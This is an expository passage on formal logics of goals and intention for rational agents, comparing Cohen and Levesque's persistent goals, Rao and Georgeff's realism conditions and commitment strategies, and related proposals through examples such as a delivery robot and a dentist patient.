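At 11:00 the robot learns that the bridge will reopen. Its beliefs are now compatible with two kinds of future, one in which it delivers the sample that afternoon and one in which it stays in the depot and the sample never arrives. It could choose only futures of the first kind, only futures of the second, or a mixture. All three options satisfy realism and consistency, but the robot has the goal again only if it chooses futures of the first kind alone, and the definition doesn't require this. The commitment from 9:00 doesn't require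 it either, because it only required the robot to have a certain belief before dropping the goal, and at 10:00 the robot did. Whether the robot has a persistent goal at 11:00 depends on what it chooses then and what it does afterwards, not on what it used to pursue. There is also no operator for desire that could preserve the old aim between 10:00 and 11:00.

Shapiro and Brewka address this gap in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, and they know of no earlier approach that had considered it. Their agent keeps a list of requests, which are things others have asked it to do, ranked by priority. Its goals are the requests it selects from that list. It selects as many as its beliefs allow it to satisfy together, and uses the ranking to choose between requests that conflict. At 10:00 the robot would drop the delivery from its goals but keep the request on its list. At 11:00 the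 delivery would fit its beliefs again, and the robot would take it up unless a more important request now conflicted with it. The same method would help the courier, since the agent checks the whole set of goals against its beliefs and gives up only what it must. Both solutions depend on the requests behind the goals, which don't have to be feasible. An agent loses a request only when whoever made it cancels it.

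### Intending to act

Everything so far concerns goals that some state of affairs come about. An intention also involves the agent's own action. Cohen and Levesque define an intention to do an action $a$ as

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(a)\equiv\text{P-GOAL}\big(\mathrm{DONE}(\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{HAPPENS}(a))?;\,a)\big).$$

The question mark stands for a test that a condition holds, and the semicolon means "and then". The agent has a persistent goal to have done $a$ immediately after believing that it was about to do $a$. A man who intends to ring a bell and then rings it by stumbling against it has not carried out his intention, because he didn't believe beforehand that he was about to ring it.

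An intention to bring about a *state* $p$ is more complicated, because the agent may not yet know how it will do so. Here the agent has a persistent goal to have done some sequence of actions $e$ that ended with $p$ being true. Just before starting, it must have believed that something it was about to do would bring about $p$, and its chosen futures must not have excluded $e$ as the way of doing it:

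$$\text{P-GOAL}\big(\exists e\,\mathrm{DONE}\big([\mathrm{BEL}(\exists e'\,\mathrm{HAPPENS}(e';p?))\wedge\neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\neg\mathrm{HAPPENS}(e;p?))]?;\,e;\,p?\big)\big).$$

The condition on $e$ deals with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew has killed his uncle, but not as he intended. In the futures he had chosen, he killed his uncle at the house, not in a crash. When he learns who the pedestrian was, he must drop the intention as impossible to achieve, though a simple persistent goal that the uncle be dead would have been achieved.

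Intentions and persistent goals can therefore end at different times. Once the robot with the broken wheel believes it will never deliver the sample itself, it loses its intention to deliver, because the content of that intention is its own action. Its persistent goal that the sample reach the laboratory lasts as long as it believes its colleague might get the sample there. A persistent goal can thus outlast an intention, but it still depends on the agent's belief that somebody or something may achieve it. In the original example nobody else can make the delivery, so the robot loses both the intention and the goal at 10:00.

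A failed attempt ends neither. If the robot takes a wrong turning and finds itself back at the depot, it believes that the sample has not arrived but doesn't believe that the sample never will, so it has to keep its goal. Creel lists this tendency to try again among the requirements that Cohen and Levesque set for a theory of intention. The definitions ensure only that the agent keeps its goal, and it must still find something new to try.

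The reason for a goal can often lapse. Cohen and Levesque therefore let an agent hold a persistent goal relative to a condition $q$, and drop the goal if it comes to believe that $q$ is false. For the robot, $q$ might be that the laboratory still needs the sample. It might also be that another agent still intends something, which gives Cohen and Levesque a preliminary account of commitments between people. In *The Adaptive Agent Architecture*, Kumar, Cohen and Levesque use the same kind of condition for teams, whose members can abandon a joint goal once they mutually believe that it has been achieved, that it never will be, or that the reason for it is gone. Realism does not force an agent to drop a goal whose reason has lapsed. If the robot believes that the laboratory no longer needs the sample, this is true in all of its chosen futures, but the sample can still arrive in them. The robot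 may therefore stop or drive on, and a designer who wants it to stop has to add a rule.

### Goals to keep something true

Some goals are to keep a condition true, such as a robot's goal of keeping its battery charged or a hospital's goal of keeping blood in stock. An achievement goal does not suit this purpose, because an agent can have one only while it believes that the condition is false, and must drop it on coming to believe that the condition is true. A robot with an achievement goal of being charged would charge itself once and then have no goal to stay charged.

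Kumar and Cohen define a *maintenance goal* for such cases. Under their definition, which Kaminka, Yakir and colleagues report in *Towards Collaborative Task and Team Maintenance*, an agent with a goal to maintain $p$ adopts the goal that $p$ eventually be true whenever it does not believe $p$. Doubt is enough to trigger this, whereas an achievement goal requires the agent to believe that $p$ is false. The maintenance goal is persistent if the agent keeps it at least until it believes that maintaining $p$ is impossible or that the goal is irrelevant, so the agent does not drop it when $p$ becomes true, as it would an achievement goal.

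Kumar, Cohen and Levesque apply the idea to brokers, programs that pass requests between other programs. When a broker crashes, the programs that relied on it can no longer send requests through it. They therefore give the team of brokers a maintenance goal of having at least a certain number of members. In their example, the minimum is three, and they kill one broker. Once the two survivors mutually believe that the team has too few members, they acquire a joint achievement goal of having three brokers. One of them asks another program on the network to start a new broker, which joins the team. The team then drops the achievement goal because it believes the goal has been achieved, but it keeps the maintenance goal and would acquire a new achievement goal after the next crash.

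A goal of this kind leads to action only after something has gone wrong or come into doubt. Kaminka and colleagues think this is too late for some tasks. If one robot has to follow another at a fixed distance, the leader can help by repeatedly announcing its position so that the follower can adjust its speed before the gap grows too wide. They added such preventive behaviour to two systems for controlling teams, one for characters in virtual worlds and one for physical robots. They report significantly better performance in every domain they tried than with achievement goals alone or with each agent maintaining the condition individually.

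Of these goal types, a maintenance goal is the closest to a lasting want, because it can give rise to many short-lived goals and outlast them all. The agent still drops it on coming to believe that it can't be maintained, and the definition includes no rule for restoring it if the agent later changes its mind.

### From persistence to success

Cohen and Levesque prove a theorem that links persistence to results. Call an agent *competent* about $p$ if $p$ is true whenever the agent believes it. The theorem is that if an agent has a persistent goal that $p$, is always competent about $p$, and will not come to believe that $p$ is hopeless before it drops the goal, then $p$ eventually comes true:

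$$\begin{aligned}\big[\,&\text{P-GOAL}(p)\wedge\Box\,\mathrm{COMPETENT}(p)\\&\wedge\neg\mathrm{BEFORE}\big(\mathrm{BEL}(\Box\neg p),\neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}(p))\big)\big]\to\Diamond p.\end{aligned}$$

The proof is short.

1. At some time the agent drops the goal. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody pursues a goal forever, an assumption they call *no infinite persistence*.
2. By the "before" clause, the agent has by then believed either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true.
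3. It has not believed that $p$ will never be true, so it has believed $p$.
4. It is competent about $p$, so $p$ was true when it believed it.

The proof never requires the agent to act. Munindar Singh made this the main point of a 1992 critique, with an example that Creel quotes. Singh adopts a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe that Kohl won't get there, and he is never wrong when he believes that Kohl is there. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if Singh doesn't help and Kohl doesn't try or even know that anyone has this goal.

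The logic excludes certain histories; it doesn't give Singh any power over Kohl. If Kohl never climbs Everest, then Singh must at some point lose hope, or wrongly believe that Kohl has made it, or keep the goal forever. The example rules out the first two, and the assumption of no infinite persistence rules out the third. The theory therefore excludes a person who has accurate beliefs and keeps hoping for something that never happens, though such a person is possible. Singh argued that Cohen and Levesque had stated the assumption badly, because it doesn't exclude agents that put things off forever, as they had intended it to. He also pointed out that the theory doesn't assume that an agent who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

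Creel's thesis proposes a repair, and Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a shorter paper with the same title, present a revised version. They distinguish two strengths of intention. An agent *weakly* intends $p$ if it has a persistent goal to have done something that ended with $p$ being true, whether or not it has a plan yet. It *strongly* intends $p$ if it also believes that a particular sequence of actions, starting now, will bring about $p$:

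$$\begin{aligned}\text{WEAK-INTEND}(p)&\equiv\text{P-GOAL}(\exists a\,\mathrm{DONE}(a;p?)),\\ \mathrm{INTEND}'(p)&\equiv\exists e\,[\text{WEAK-INTEND}(p)\wedge\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{HAPPENS}(e;p?))].\end{aligned}$$

They then add an assumption of *no infinite deferral*. If an agent has a persistent goal that $p$ and does not come to believe the goal hopeless before dropping it, then at some time the agent strongly intends $p$. So the agent must eventually either believe the goal hopeless or have a plan that it expects to work. If it is right about the plan, its actions bring about $p$.

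This formula brings back action, but it is weaker than its name suggests. It uses the same "before" condition as the theorem, and that condition holds trivially for an agent that never drops its goal. An agent could therefore keep a goal forever, never plan for it, and still satisfy the assumption of no infinite deferral. Some further assumption has to stop agents from keeping goals forever. Creel's thesis replaces the original assumption with a narrower version that covers only weak intentions. Singh has no weak intention in the example, because his goal is for Kohl to be on the summit, not for himself to do anything about it. He can therefore keep the goal forever without Kohl ever reaching the summit. Creel and colleagues present no infinite deferral as an addition. If the original assumption also stays, so does the theorem, because adding an assumption to a logic never removes anything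 that already followed. Kohl still reaches the summit, though only in histories where Singh at some time has a plan that he is sure will put Kohl there.

The new definitions also have problems. Chisholm's nephew *weakly* intended to kill his uncle, and Creel accepts that the crash fulfils that intention under the new definition. A strong intention requires the agent to be certain of success, so Bratman, who doubts as he cycles that he will remember the bookstore, can only weakly intend to stop there. The new definitions also leave the dropping rule unchanged. A weak intention is a persistent goal, so the delivery robot would still lose its intention at 10:00 and have no guarantee of regaining it at 11:00.

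Singh raised two other problems. One is that, in Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent can't intend to repeat an action it has just intentionally completed. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal's content is false, but the agent believes it has just done the action. Creel and colleagues answer that agents intend actions for the sake of outcomes, which usually differ from one repetition to the next. For example, a lumberjack who swings the axe again intends a deeper cut.

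The other problem concerns agents with several intentions at once. A waiter has orders for a coffee and a tea. He picks up a cup before deciding which to pour first, because that depends on which is ready. To fulfil either intention under the original definition, he would have to believe, before picking up the cup, that he was about to perform the whole sequence of actions for that drink. He doesn't believe this about either drink, so he fulfils neither intention even though he serves both. With weak intentions, he can commit to both orders and decide the sequence as he goes.

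## How strictly beliefs limit goals

Realism makes an agent give up a hopeless goal, but it also turns everything the agent believes into a goal. In 1991, Rao and Georgeff proposed two other conditions, strong realism and weak realism, which also rule out hopeless goals but treat uncertain goals and expected events differently.

### Three conditions

Realism, as before, keeps $G$ inside $B$:

$$G\subseteq B,\qquad \mathrm{BEL}(p)\to\mathrm{GOAL}(p).$$

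Weak realism requires only that the two sets share at least one world:

$$B\cap G\neq\varnothing,\qquad \mathrm{GOAL}(p)\to\neg\mathrm{BEL}(\neg p).$$

If $p$ is a goal, it is true in the shared world, so the agent can't believe that $p$ is false.

Strong realism uses the tree-shaped worlds of Rao and Georgeff's logic. $\mathrm{optional}(\psi)$ means that $\psi$ is true on at least one branch, and $\mathrm{inevitable}(\psi)$ means that it is true on every branch. Cutting branches off a tree leaves a sub-tree, and a tree also counts as a sub-tree of itself. Rao and Georgeff require every tree in $B$ to have a sub-tree in $G$:

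$$\forall b\in B\;\exists g\in G:\ g\sqsubseteq b,\qquad \mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\psi)\to\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\psi).$$

Here $\psi$ is a simple statement about a branch, such as "the sample arrives". Suppose the sample arrives on some branch of every goal tree. Each belief tree contains one of those goal trees, so the sample also arrives on some branch of each belief tree. The agent therefore believes that the delivery is an option.

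Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, leaves out the branches and writes strong realism as $B\subseteq G$, the reverse of realism. Because worlds are trees, this only requires an agent to believe that it could achieve all its goals, whereas if worlds were single lines of events, the agent would have to believe that it *will* achieve them. The names can mislead, since Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, use "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's condition in one place and for Rao and Georgeff's in another.

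The three conditions disagree at 9:30, when the delivery robot hears that high winds may close the bridge. Suppose it can either set out or stay, and has no idea what the wind will do. Rao and Georgeff use branches for what the agent can choose and separate trees for what it is uncertain about, so $B$ contains two trees:

| | Robot sets out | Robot stays |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1$: the bridge stays open | sample arrives | sample does not arrive |
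| $b_2$: the wind closes the bridge | sample does not arrive | sample does not arrive |

Realism and weak realism can be applied here by treating each of the four branches as a separate world. The robot can then choose only the future at the top left, which is in $B$, so both conditions allow the delivery as a goal. Strong realism forbids it because $G$ must contain a sub-tree of $b_2$, and the sample doesn't arrive on any branch of $b_2$, so there is at least one goal world where it doesn't arrive. At 9:00, when the robot was sure of the bridge, $B$ contained only $b_1$ and strong realism allowed the goal.

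The same reasoning covers other beliefs. An agent believes $p$ possible if $p$ comes true on some but not all branches of every belief tree, impossible if $p$ comes true on no branch of any tree, and inevitable if $p$ comes true on every branch of every tree. It has no opinion if $p$ comes true on at least one branch of some trees but on no branch of others.

| What the agent believes about $p$ | Realism | Strong realism | Weak realism |
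|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | $p$ may be a goal | $p$ may be a goal | $p$ may be a goal |
| No opinion | $p$ may be a goal | $p$ can't be a goal | $p$ may be a goal |
| Impossible | $p$ can't be a goal | $p$ can't be a goal | $p$ can't be a goal |
| Inevitable | $p$ must be a goal | $p$ may be a goal | $p$ may be a goal |

All three conditions therefore make the robot give up its goal at 10:00, when it believes that the sample will never arrive.

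Strong realism separates "possible" from "no opinion" in an odd way. The textbook chapter *Formal Methods in DAI* describes a man who desires to win a lottery and intends to buy a ticket, but doesn't believe he will win. If the ticket has a number printed on it, then in most of the trees he considers possible, another number comes up and he wins on no branch, so under strong realism he can't have winning as a goal. If he picks his own number, every tree has a branch on which he picks correctly and wins. Winning then counts as an option and can be a goal, although his chances are no better. Strong realism requires that a successful course of action exist, but not that the agent can tell which one it is.

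### The fit with Bratman

Under Bratman's asymmetry thesis, an agent's intentions must not contradict its beliefs, but the agent need not believe that it will succeed. Weak realism applies this requirement, which is Bratman's strong consistency, to goals instead of intentions. Each goal is true in every world in $G$, so all the agent's goals and beliefs are true together in any world that lies in both $B$ and $G$.

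Strong realism requires more, although it can handle Bratman's own example. As he cycles home, he believes he can stop at the bookstore and only doubts that he will remember to, so stopping can be his goal. Strong realism can't handle doubt about whether an option exists, such as the robot's at 9:30. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) accept that their strong realism captures only a weak form of the asymmetry, and they develop weak realism by combining strong realism with Cohen and Levesque's approach. A defender of strong realism could draw the robot's trees differently. Rao and Georgeff let an option depend on what other agents do, so if a bridge keeper decides whether to close the bridge, a designer might draw that decision as two branches of a single tree. The delivery would then be an option, and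 the robot could keep its goal.

Branching creates a difficulty for weak realism as well. Bratman objects to intending what one believes one *won't* do, even if one could. On trees, however, weak realism only forbids a goal that the agent believes will inevitably fail. If Bratman is certain that he will forget the bookstore, stopping there is still on one of the branches, and nothing marks that branch as one he won't take. *Formal Methods in DAI* adds an operator that picks out the branch the world will really follow. Weak realism on single lines of events fits Bratman's view best, because there a belief that he won't stop rules out the goal without the operator.

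Rao and Georgeff extended the asymmetry to every pair of attitudes, which gives nine principles. Three forbid inconsistencies, such as intending something while believing it impossible. Under the other six, having one attitude must not automatically entail having another. According to the results that Fasli reproduces, weak realism satisfies all nine, while realism and strong realism each fail three. This comparison slightly overstates weak realism's advantage, because one of the six principles requires that an agent be able to intend something without desiring it. Failing that principle is not a flaw if an intention is by definition a goal that the agent has committed itself to.

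Weak realism compares beliefs, goals and intentions only in pairs, so an agent can satisfy it and still hold three attitudes that are incompatible together. Suppose a traveller is sure to leave on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. She believes that she won't leave on Wednesday, has the goal of not leaving on Monday, and intends not to leave on Tuesday. Any two of these attitudes are compatible, but together they rule out all three days. One of Fasli's variants excludes this case. It keeps the weak link between beliefs and desires but requires the agent to desire whatever it intends. The traveller would then desire not to leave on Monday and not to leave on Tuesday, and together these desires would conflict with her belief about Wednesday.

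Rao and Georgeff think different conditions suit different agents, and Fasli agrees. A program that trades on a stock exchange has to take on aims it may be unable to achieve, but Fasli wants an air-traffic controller to be strictly cautious. A designer could reasonably choose strong realism for the controller even though weak realism is closer to how people plan.

### The dentist

The bottom row of the table shows the drawback of realism. If someone believes at midnight that the sun will rise, sunrise becomes one of her achievement goals. It is even a persistent goal if she keeps expecting it until she sees it. The robot's goal at 10:00 is stranger, because it believes that the sample will never arrive and so, by realism, has the goal that the sample never arrive.

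Foreseen side effects become goals in the same way. In the standard example, a patient wants the dentist to fill a tooth and is certain that this will hurt. Let $f$ be "the dentist fills the tooth" and $h$ be "it hurts".

1. She has chosen futures in which the dentist fills the tooth: $\mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond f)$.
2. She believes that filling it always hurts: $\mathrm{BEL}(\Box(f\to h))$.
3. By realism, this is also true in all her chosen futures: $\mathrm{GOAL}(\Box(f\to h))$.
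4. So it hurts at some time in every future she has chosen: $\mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond h)$.

Fasli gives the example of a bomber who intends to destroy a weapons factory and believes that this will kill the children in a nearby school. If realism holds for intentions as well as goals, the bomber also intends to kill the children.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, say that their theory shows how agents can avoid intending all the side effects they foresee. On their account, an intention must be a persistent goal, which an agent drops only if she believes that it has been achieved or never will be. Suppose the patient learns in the waiting room that the dentist has a good anaesthetic. She stops expecting pain and drops it from her chosen futures, although she believes neither that she has felt it nor that she never will. Pain was therefore never a persistent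 goal, so she did not intend it.

Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if the patient's belief changes at some point. If nobody mentions the anaesthetic, she expects pain until the drill starts, and pain is a persistent goal after all. Two patients could arrive with the same beliefs and the same attitude to pain, yet only one would have pain as a persistent goal, because the other will later be told about the anaesthetic. This seems a fair criticism, since whether someone is aiming at pain should depend on what she is trying to do, not on what she is told later.

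Strong realism allows a model in which pain is not a goal at all. Let $B$ contain one tree $b$ with two branches. On one she goes to the dentist, who fills the tooth, and it hurts. On the other she stays at home, with no filling and no pain. Let $G$ contain two trees:

- $g_1$ is $b$ with the second branch cut off, so the dentist fills the tooth and it hurts.
- $g_2$ has a single branch, on which the dentist fills the tooth and it doesn't hurt.

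The belief tree $b$ has the sub-tree $g_1$ in $G$, so the model satisfies strong realism. The dentist fills the tooth in both goal trees, which makes the filling a goal. The filling hurts in $g_1$ but not in $g_2$, so neither pain nor its absence is a goal. When the patient plans, she can still use her belief that the filling will hurt. In Rao and Georgeff's version, she might take a strong painkiller with her.

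Rao and Georgeff built strong realism on branching futures, but branching alone doesn't remove the side effect. If $G$ contained only sub-trees of $b$, every filling in it would hurt, because cutting off branches can't produce a painless one. The side effect disappears because $G$ also contains $g_2$, a tree the patient is certain does not describe the real world. Rao and Georgeff's proof relies on goal worlds of this kind, which realism forbids. Branching lets the patient believe that the filling is an option without already believing that she will go. Under weak realism, the side effect can be avoided without any branches, since $G$ can contain a painless future as long as it also shares a painful one with $B$.

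Neither condition requires $G$ to contain a tree like $g_2$. A model with $g_1$ alone also satisfies strong realism, and in that model pain is a goal. A designer who wants to keep side effects out of an agent's goals therefore has to supply suitable worlds outside the agent's beliefs. These worlds can be understood as outcomes the agent would also accept, such as a painless filling, which the patient would be happy with but doesn't expect.

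### Konolige and Pollack's alternative

Some side effects follow from logic alone, so they occur whichever worlds are in $G$. If an agent posts a letter in every world in $G$, then in every one of those worlds she posts it or burns it. An agent with the goal of posting a letter therefore also has the goal of posting or burning it. The same is true of intentions in Rao and Georgeff's logic, where an agent also intends every logical truth.

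Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack, in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993), attribute the problem to this way of defining the attitudes, which logicians call normal modal logic. They instead represent the agent's intentions explicitly, as a collection of *scenarios*. A scenario is the set of worlds in which a particular statement is true. The agent intends $p$ only if the set of all $p$-worlds is in the collection. For the patient, the collection contains the set of worlds in which the dentist fills the tooth but not the set in which it hurts, so she doesn't intend the pain, however certain she is of it. The worlds in which an agent posts or burns the letter also form a different set from those in which the agent posts it, so the agent can intend one without the other. Konolige and Pollack arrange the scenarios in a graph that shows which intentions are means to others.

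This approach separates what an agent intends from what its beliefs allow. A designer can still test feasibility by requiring at least one world in $B$ to lie in all of the agent's scenarios. This requirement is weak realism again, but it no longer affects what counts as an intention.

The drawback is that some useful inferences no longer follow. For example, we can't conclude that a shopper who intends to buy bread and milk intends to buy milk. Meyer and colleagues report the same loss in a later logic by Su and others, which also avoids side effects by giving up the usual definition. A designer can add such inferences back as separate rules, but has to decide which ones to allow. An agent that represents its intentions as sets of worlds also can't distinguish between two statements that are true in exactly the same worlds. These drawbacks seem acceptable in the ordinary dentist case, because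 the representation directly specifies what the patient is aiming at.

### What the D stands for

In their 1991 architecture paper, Rao and Georgeff distinguish goals from desires partly by the agent's belief that its goals are achievable. They call their formal operator GOAL.

In 1995, Rao and Georgeff restated the same conditions with "desire" in place of "goal". Under strong realism, an agent who desires to achieve something believes it to be an option. Under realism, an agent desires whatever it believes. When the delivery robot comes to believe at 10:00 that the sample will never arrive, this version of realism implies that the robot *desires* that the sample never arrive. The implication is awkward but defensible for goals, since the robot can now choose only among futures without the delivery, but it is wrong for desires, because the robot may want the delivery as much as ever.

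The change is substantive, because the 1995 paper also builds desires out of beliefs. It starts from a decision tree, a diagram of an agent's choices and the chance events that may follow, with a payoff at the end of each path. It splits this diagram into one tree for each way the chance events might turn out. The probabilities of these trees represent the agent's beliefs, and the payoffs on their paths represent its desires. Both attitudes therefore use the same trees, except that the designer may delete paths with no payoff from the desire trees. An outcome that the agent believes impossible is left out of the trees before the logic is applied, so it can't have a payoff and the agent can't desire it.

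Meyer and colleagues describe Cohen and Levesque's goals as desires already filtered by the agent's beliefs about what it can realise, and rename the operator "preference". *Formal Methods in DAI* says that philosophers allow desires to be inconsistent, and calls its own assumption that desires are consistent "a great simplification".

Hu, Fang and Shi (2004) argue in *The rationality of agents and the weak realism constraint for intentions* that a rational agent's desires should be consistent, though they accept that human desires can conflict. Even if they are right, desires can be consistent without being feasible. A robot whose only desire is to deliver the sample can keep that desire without inconsistency after the bridge closes. It drops the desire at 10:00 because of the link between desire and belief, which all three forms of realism impose.

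A designer can instead apply the link between beliefs and goals only when the agent selects its goals, as in da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation*. Their agent has degrees of belief, which must be consistent, and degrees of desire, which need not be. Rules generate the desires from what the agent believes and already wants. The agent then looks for the sets of desires that are most possible given its beliefs, and adopts the most desirable set as its goals.

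Their example is a researcher, Dr Gent, who has had a paper accepted at a conference in Lisbon. His co-author was going to present it but now says he can't. Dr Gent knows the man often changes his mind, so he believes him only to degree 0.75. Dr Gent desires to degree 1 to pay the registration fee, and to degree 0.75 to have both a flight and a hotel room, but he doesn't desire the flight without the room. He also desires, to degree 0.75, to present the paper without paying the fee, although he is certain the organisers won't allow it. For now, his only goal is to pay the fee. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi prove that their method doesn't force an agent to adopt believed facts or foreseen side effects as goals. They also call Dr Gent's desire to present without paying "absolutely legitimate and rational". It remains a desire even though it fails the test for goals, like the robot's wish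 to deliver the sample while the bridge is closed.

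## Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Strong realism limits which goals an agent can have at a given moment, but it doesn't determine how long the agent keeps an intention. Cohen and Levesque built their answer into the definition of intention, while Rao and Georgeff (1991) stated theirs as separate axioms about how intentions change over time. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent that abandons its intentions after a minute still has intentions, but it follows a different *commitment strategy*, a general policy for keeping and dropping them. A designer can therefore give an air-traffic controller one strategy and a delivery robot another without changing what "intend" means.

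In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff divide a commitment into two parts. The commitment condition is what the agent commits to maintaining, and the termination condition is what releases the agent from doing so. They allow only intentions in the commitment condition, because an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires. A robot can decide whether to keep its intention to cross a bridge, but not whether to keep believing that the bridge is open.

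### The three axioms

Rao and Georgeff call their three strategies blind, single-minded and open-minded. The axioms all have the same form:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond p)\to\mathrm{inevitable}\big(\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond p)\;\mathsf{U}\;X\big).$$

If the agent intends that $p$ come true on every branch, then whatever happens it keeps this intention until $X$ is true. The strategies differ only in $X$, the termination condition:

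| Strategy | $X$ | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | $\mathrm{BEL}(p)$ | it believes that $p$ is true |
| Single-minded | $\mathrm{BEL}(p)\vee\neg\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond p)$ | it believes that $p$ is true, or no longer believes that $p$ is an option |
| Open-minded | $\mathrm{BEL}(p)\vee\neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond p)$ | it believes that $p$ is true, or no longer has $p$ as a goal |

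The "until" here, written $\mathsf{U}$, is weak, meaning that it also holds if $X$ never comes true and the agent keeps the intention forever. The statement $p$ can describe an action, such as driving over the bridge, or a state, such as the sample being at the laboratory, so an agent can be committed to a means or to an end. The axioms don't cover intentions that merely keep something possible, such as a robot's intention to save enough battery for a second trip that it may never make.

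### Which changes reach the intention

Rao and Georgeff link intentions to goals in the same way that strong realism links goals to beliefs, so each goal tree must have a sub-tree among the trees the agent intends. An agent with an intention therefore has a matching goal and a matching belief:

1. The agent intends that $p$ come true on every branch.
2. Every tree has at least one branch, so the agent also intends that $p$ come true on some branch.
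3. By the link between intentions and goals, it has the goal that $p$ be an option.
4. By strong realism, it believes that $p$ is an option.

When a single-minded robot comes to believe at 10:00 that the bridge has closed for good, it loses the belief in step 4. Its axiom then permits it to drop the intention, and strong realism requires it to. The "before" clause and realism combine in the same way in Cohen and Levesque's logic. An open-minded robot also drops the intention, because it can't have the goal without the belief.

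A blind robot can't respond like this. Its axiom forbids it from dropping the intention before it believes that the sample has arrived, and step 4 implies that it must keep believing until then that the sample can arrive. It can satisfy both requirements only by refusing to believe that the bridge has closed for good. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff described the blind agent as one that denies any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. This fits badly with their remark that agents don't control their beliefs. A designer could give up strong realism and build a robot that believes the bridge has closed for good and drives on anyway, but that robot would violate Bratman's consistency norm.

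Now suppose the bridge stays open, but at 9:15 the laboratory cancels the test and the robot no longer wants to deliver the sample. The blind and single-minded robots must both keep the intention to deliver it, because neither believes that the sample has arrived and both still believe that it can. By step 3, they must also keep the delivery as a goal. Of the three strategies, only open-minded commitment lets an agent drop a goal, and the intention with it, when it no longer wants the outcome.

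The open-minded axiom doesn't restrict when or why an agent gives up its goals. A robot that abandoned its delivery whenever a bird flew past would still satisfy the axiom, as long as it dropped the goal as well as the intention.

### Doubt and impossibility

A persistent goal can end in failure only when the agent believes that $p$ will never be true, $\mathrm{BEL}(\Box\neg p)$. A single-minded agent can drop its intention when it merely *stops believing* that $p$ is an option, $\neg\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond p)$. The difference is easy to miss because ordinary English describes both agents as carrying on until they think success is impossible.

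The two conditions give different results at 9:30, when the delivery robot hears that high winds may close the bridge. It no longer believes that the delivery is an option, because the sample can't arrive in the trees where the wind closes the bridge, but it doesn't believe that the sample will never arrive either. With a persistent goal, it has to keep going. With a single-minded intention, it may stop, and under strong realism it must. If the wind dies down at 9:45, a robot with the persistent goal is well on its way, but a single-minded robot that stopped no longer intends to deliver anything. Forgetting could also let a single-minded robot drop its intention without any bad news, for example if it lost its map and with it any view about whether there was a bridge.

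A persistent goal can also end when a single-minded commitment would continue. The man who is certain that he and his brother will never speak loses a persistent goal of speaking to him, but he would keep a single-minded commitment because he still believes that he could phone. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic can't express his belief that they won't speak because, as Khan points out in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals* (2007), it describes possible and inevitable futures but can't pick out the actual one.

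Whether doubt should be enough to make an agent drop a commitment depends on the task. The scheduling agent in Sydney's air-traffic system is single-mindedly committed to a landing sequence. According to Rao and Georgeff, it keeps to the sequence until it believes all the aircraft have landed in that order, or until it does not believe the next aircraft can meet its assigned time. Under classical decision theory, it would recalculate the whole sequence whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still land on schedule. Dropping the sequence on doubt seems right here, since an agent that waited until it was certain an aircraft would miss its slot would have little time to find another. But a delivery robot that stopped at every bad forecast would give up many deliveries that would have succeeded.

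### The success theorem

Rao and Georgeff prove that an agent with any of these strategies will, under certain conditions, eventually believe that it has succeeded. For the blind agent, the result is

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond p)\to\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\,\mathrm{BEL}(p).$$

The proof needs a further axiom, *no infinite deferral*, which requires the agent to drop every intention eventually:

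$$\mathrm{INTEND}(p)\to\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\,\neg\mathrm{INTEND}(p).$$

Despite its name, this is closer to Cohen and Levesque's assumption of no infinite persistence than to Creel's assumption of no infinite deferral, which requires the agent to form a plan. The proof then has three steps.

1. On each branch, the blind agent keeps its intention until it believes $p$, or keeps it forever.
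2. No infinite deferral rules out keeping it forever.
3. So on each branch the agent believes $p$ at some time.

A single-minded agent might instead drop its intention because it no longer believes that $p$ is an option. The single-minded version of the theorem therefore adds the condition that, whatever happens, the agent keeps believing $p$ is an option until it believes $p$. The open-minded version requires the agent to keep the goal, whatever happens, until it believes $p$.

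If the agent is also competent, meaning that its beliefs are true, then $p$ does come true. Rao and Georgeff admit that competence is hard for real agents to achieve because it requires true beliefs about the future, and they suggest limiting it to beliefs about the present or about simple actions. Without competence, a blind robot must still come to believe falsely that the sample has arrived, even if the bridge never reopens.

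The no-infinite-deferral axiom also makes an agent drop an intention after achieving it. Without the axiom, a robot that has delivered the sample could keep the intention indefinitely, because "eventually $p$" is true in this logic if $p$ is already true. Rao and Georgeff state the axiom for every intention, but it can't hold for all of them, because their agents always intend every logical truth and so can never stop intending one. They suggest restricting the axiom to actions because an agent may need to keep a maintenance goal. This restriction would also exclude the logical truths, though the theorem would then presumably cover only intentions to act.

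Rao and Georgeff say that the theorems are less useful than one would like, for two reasons. First, the proofs never use their axiom that an agent performs any simple action it intends to perform now, so the result is the same whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Singh made the same complaint about Cohen and Levesque's theorem. Second, the conditions on the single-minded and open-minded agents have to hold in the real world, and the agent can't make them hold. For example, whether the delivery robot keeps believing that it can cross depends on what it finds at the bridge.

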